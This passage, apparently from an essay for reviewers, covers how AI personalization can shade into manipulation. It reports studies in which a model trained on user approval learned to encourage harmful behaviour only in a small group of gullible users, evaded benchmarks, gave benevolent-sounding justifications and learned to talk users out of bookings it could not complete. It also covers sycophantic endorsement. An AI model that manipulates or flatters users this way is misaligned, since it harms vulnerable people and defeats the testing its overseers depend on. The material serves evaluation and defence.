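These results are reassuring about adding a demographic profile, but less so about impressions in general. The models without personal data could still adapt to everything the participants wrote during the conversation. Both studies therefore measured the effect of extra information, not what the models gained from impressions they formed themselves. A small average effect could also come from a large effect on a few people. Personalization would add 0.43 points on average if it moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else. The average can't rule this out, though nothing in the study suggests that it happened.

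Information that people don't know they are giving may affect persuasion more. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot secretly received measurements of their heart rate and pupils. Participants rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 in those conversations and 2.33 in the others. When the researchers told them about the sensing and repeated the experiment, the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33.

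Across all conversations with a clear direction, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. There was no clear sign that disclosure reduced this effect. Telling people about an influence might make it *feel* less persuasive without making it less effective. However, 24 people are too few to establish this, and disclosure always came halfway through the session, when participants may also have been getting tired.

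Another weakness of the experiment is that the chatbot also received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone when sensing was on, so those instructions may account for some of the effect. An earlier check makes this less likely, because judges rarely noticed emotional adaptation when the model had the instructions without the measurements. Giving the chatbot another participant's heart rate would be a better test.

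### What happens when approval is the goal

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to manipulate people without anyone asking it to. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage the harmful behavior.

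In the more important experiment, only 2% of the users were susceptible, and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% while still giving everyone else appropriate answers. It told the groups apart by cues in the users' backgrounds, which implied that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model also learned to target users when the researchers used other differences between the groups. After training, it could give opposite advice to two users who differed only in character.

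This meets every condition in the accounts above except possibly intent. The training rewarded the influence, the behavior arose because it worked, the users didn't know about it, and it harmed them. In its written reasoning, the model usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat a model's claim that its tailoring is benevolent as evidence that it is.

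Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity gave this model about the same scores as the original one, partly because a small random sample of users can miss the few who are susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, the probability that a random sample of $n$ users includes none of them is $0.98^n$, which is 36% for 50 users. A tester would need 149 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Testers should instead write conversations for users who might be easy to exploit, and compare the model's answers with the ones it gives to matched users who aren't.

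Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot couldn't complete a booking, the filter stopped it from falsely claiming success, and it learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, though it improved the benchmark scores.

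All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided what the susceptible ones would reward. The experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does so in commercial models.

People reward answers that may be bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. On a seven-point scale, those whose model took their side felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined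 to use it again.

The researchers used a model that disapproved of what people had done as the comparison, because they found that participants often read "neutral" answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves, including some who had behaved well. The result still undermines the common defense of tailoring that points to high ratings and returning customers. Flattery produces both, so they can't show that an answer served the user.

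### Which inferences people accept

A user can be satisfied with an answer without consenting to the impression behind it. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers things about people from their ChatGPT histories and shows them the results. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They were mostly curious rather than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

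Accurate inferences were not always useful or welcome. Of the 166 inferences participants judged accurate, they considered 23 of little use for the system to know and were uncomfortable with 15. They were also uncomfortable with 22 inaccurate ones. They reacted worst to inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, rating their comfort with these at 1.7 on average. One participant objected to being told that she might be socially isolated, which she hadn't expected her conversations to reveal.

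Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services acting on the user's behalf. Some participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, while others were content for a correct one to exist as long as nobody else could use it, and a single "delete" button doesn't let users choose between these options.

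The tool generated its own inferences, so the study doesn't show which ones ChatGPT had made. The study also had few participants, and they were unusually familiar with AI. Still, their reactions suggest that people who accept personalization in general may not accept every guess it depends on.

### What the law and company policies require

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. One provision covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

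Under the EU AI Act, distorting behavior can be a system's objective or only its effect, so a company isn't exempt just because it meant well. But it's debatable whether the word "purposefully" covers systems that learned a technique nobody designed. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was a draft, proposed interpreting the word through incentives, intent and covertness, and counted a systematic pattern of influence towards an outcome as intent. On that reading, Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot might qualify.

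Most of the tailoring researchers have measured would fall well below the law's harm threshold. Offering a skirt pattern or a slightly different list of films won't cause significant harm. Withholding a warning about medicines could, but the other conditions would still have to be met. A reviewer who asks only whether tailoring is legal will therefore approve a lot that users would object to.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said in its 2025 versions that the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't vary with how the user phrases it. It also said models shouldn't change their position just to agree with the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people through evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It rules out exploiting psychological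 weaknesses, and treats it as a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

These documents state what the companies want, which isn't evidence of what their models do. The documents are most useful as a standard to test the models against. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people. Scale is one reason to agree, because a habit that would mislead a few of one salesperson's customers could mislead millions of one model's users.

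### Four questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who has found a difference between answers to two kinds of user can ask four questions about it.

1. **Do the facts change, or only their presentation?** The reviewer should list the facts that matter before reading the answers, then check each answer for omissions as well as errors. True statements can mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of discouraging someone from boarding a plane by telling them about recent crashes.
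2. **Whose goal does the difference serve?** What is good for the user is often good for the company too, so most cases reveal little. The reviewer should look for requests where the two conflict, such as when the best answer is to buy nothing or to end the conversation.
3. **Would the user endorse the difference if told about it?** A good test is to write the disclosure in one sentence: "We left this out because you seemed to be…" The reviewer can show it, with both answers, to people like the user who haven't already been influenced by either. Asking users whether they liked the answer they got is no substitute.
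4. **Can the user see the impression and correct it?** A dashboard or a list of memories counts only if changing an entry changes the answers.

I would not let a good answer to the last question make up for a bad answer to the first. A user who doesn't know that a warning is missing has no reason to check the settings for the cause.

### Applying the questions to four cases

Suppose Tomás asks why his thread keeps snapping, and the model takes him for a novice. It says that his sewing machine is pulling the thread too tight and that he should turn the numbered dial down a little, rather than telling him to reduce the upper tension. The facts are the same, the simpler wording helps him, and he probably wouldn't mind learning why the model chose it. If he finds it patronizing, he can ask for more technical language. This tailoring serves him, provided that the simpler version keeps any safety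 advice, such as switching the machine off before rethreading the needle.

A model fails the first question if it assumes a user is conservative and therefore tells them that scientists are divided over whether people are warming the climate. The evidence doesn't depend on the user's politics. Exaggerating the certainty of a disaster for a user who seems liberal would be the same fault. Many users would also be insulted to be told, "We made the science sound weaker because you seemed conservative."

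Other changes are easier to defend. The model might use crop yields as an example for a farmer, or discuss nuclear power with someone who has said they distrust regulation. The choice of climate policy depends partly on values, so a useful answer can begin with the options that fit the user's. It should still mention the main alternatives, or the user will learn only about policies they were already likely to favor. Because the model may misjudge the user's politics, it should base even these changes on something they said, not on their hobbies or spelling.

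Suggesting cheaper options to someone who seems poor is harder to judge. The steering experiments showed that a model's impression of a user's wealth can affect the prices of the items it suggests. If a user shopping for a laptop has said they're short of money, starting with cheap ones is considerate. But suppose someone with a broken tooth asks what a dentist could do, and the model mentions only extraction because it has guessed from their grammar that they can't afford a crown. They may lose the tooth even though they would have paid for a crown or their insurance would have covered one.

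The model can avoid guessing the user's budget by asking about it or by giving the whole range with prices. The reviewer should also test users who seem rich. If the model recommends more expensive products to them for the same needs, and the company earns a commission, the tailoring may be serving the seller whether users seem rich or poor. The AI Act mentions economic vulnerability. Recommending inexpensive laptops wouldn't breach it, but steering someone in debt towards a ruinous loan might.

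The hardest case is reassuring someone who seems fragile. Suppose a woman writes that she has barely slept for worrying about a mole that has changed color. The model could tell her that most such moles are harmless but that a doctor should look at hers soon, and offer to help her make the appointment. That would adapt the tone without changing the advice. It could also tell her that it's probably nothing and she should try to rest. She might well prefer that answer, rate it highly and come back the next night, which is why it is dangerous to train models on user approval.

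The questions about endorsement and control are hard to apply here. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people afterward whether they approve of a change, but a woman who has been reassured about her mole will probably approve until she learns that it was cancerous. Showing her a panel that reads "emotionally fragile" could hurt her and would do little to help her decide. It would be better to give her control without showing her the label. The model can tell her plainly that she needs to have the mole checked, then ask whether she wants to go through the possible causes now or leave them for the doctor.
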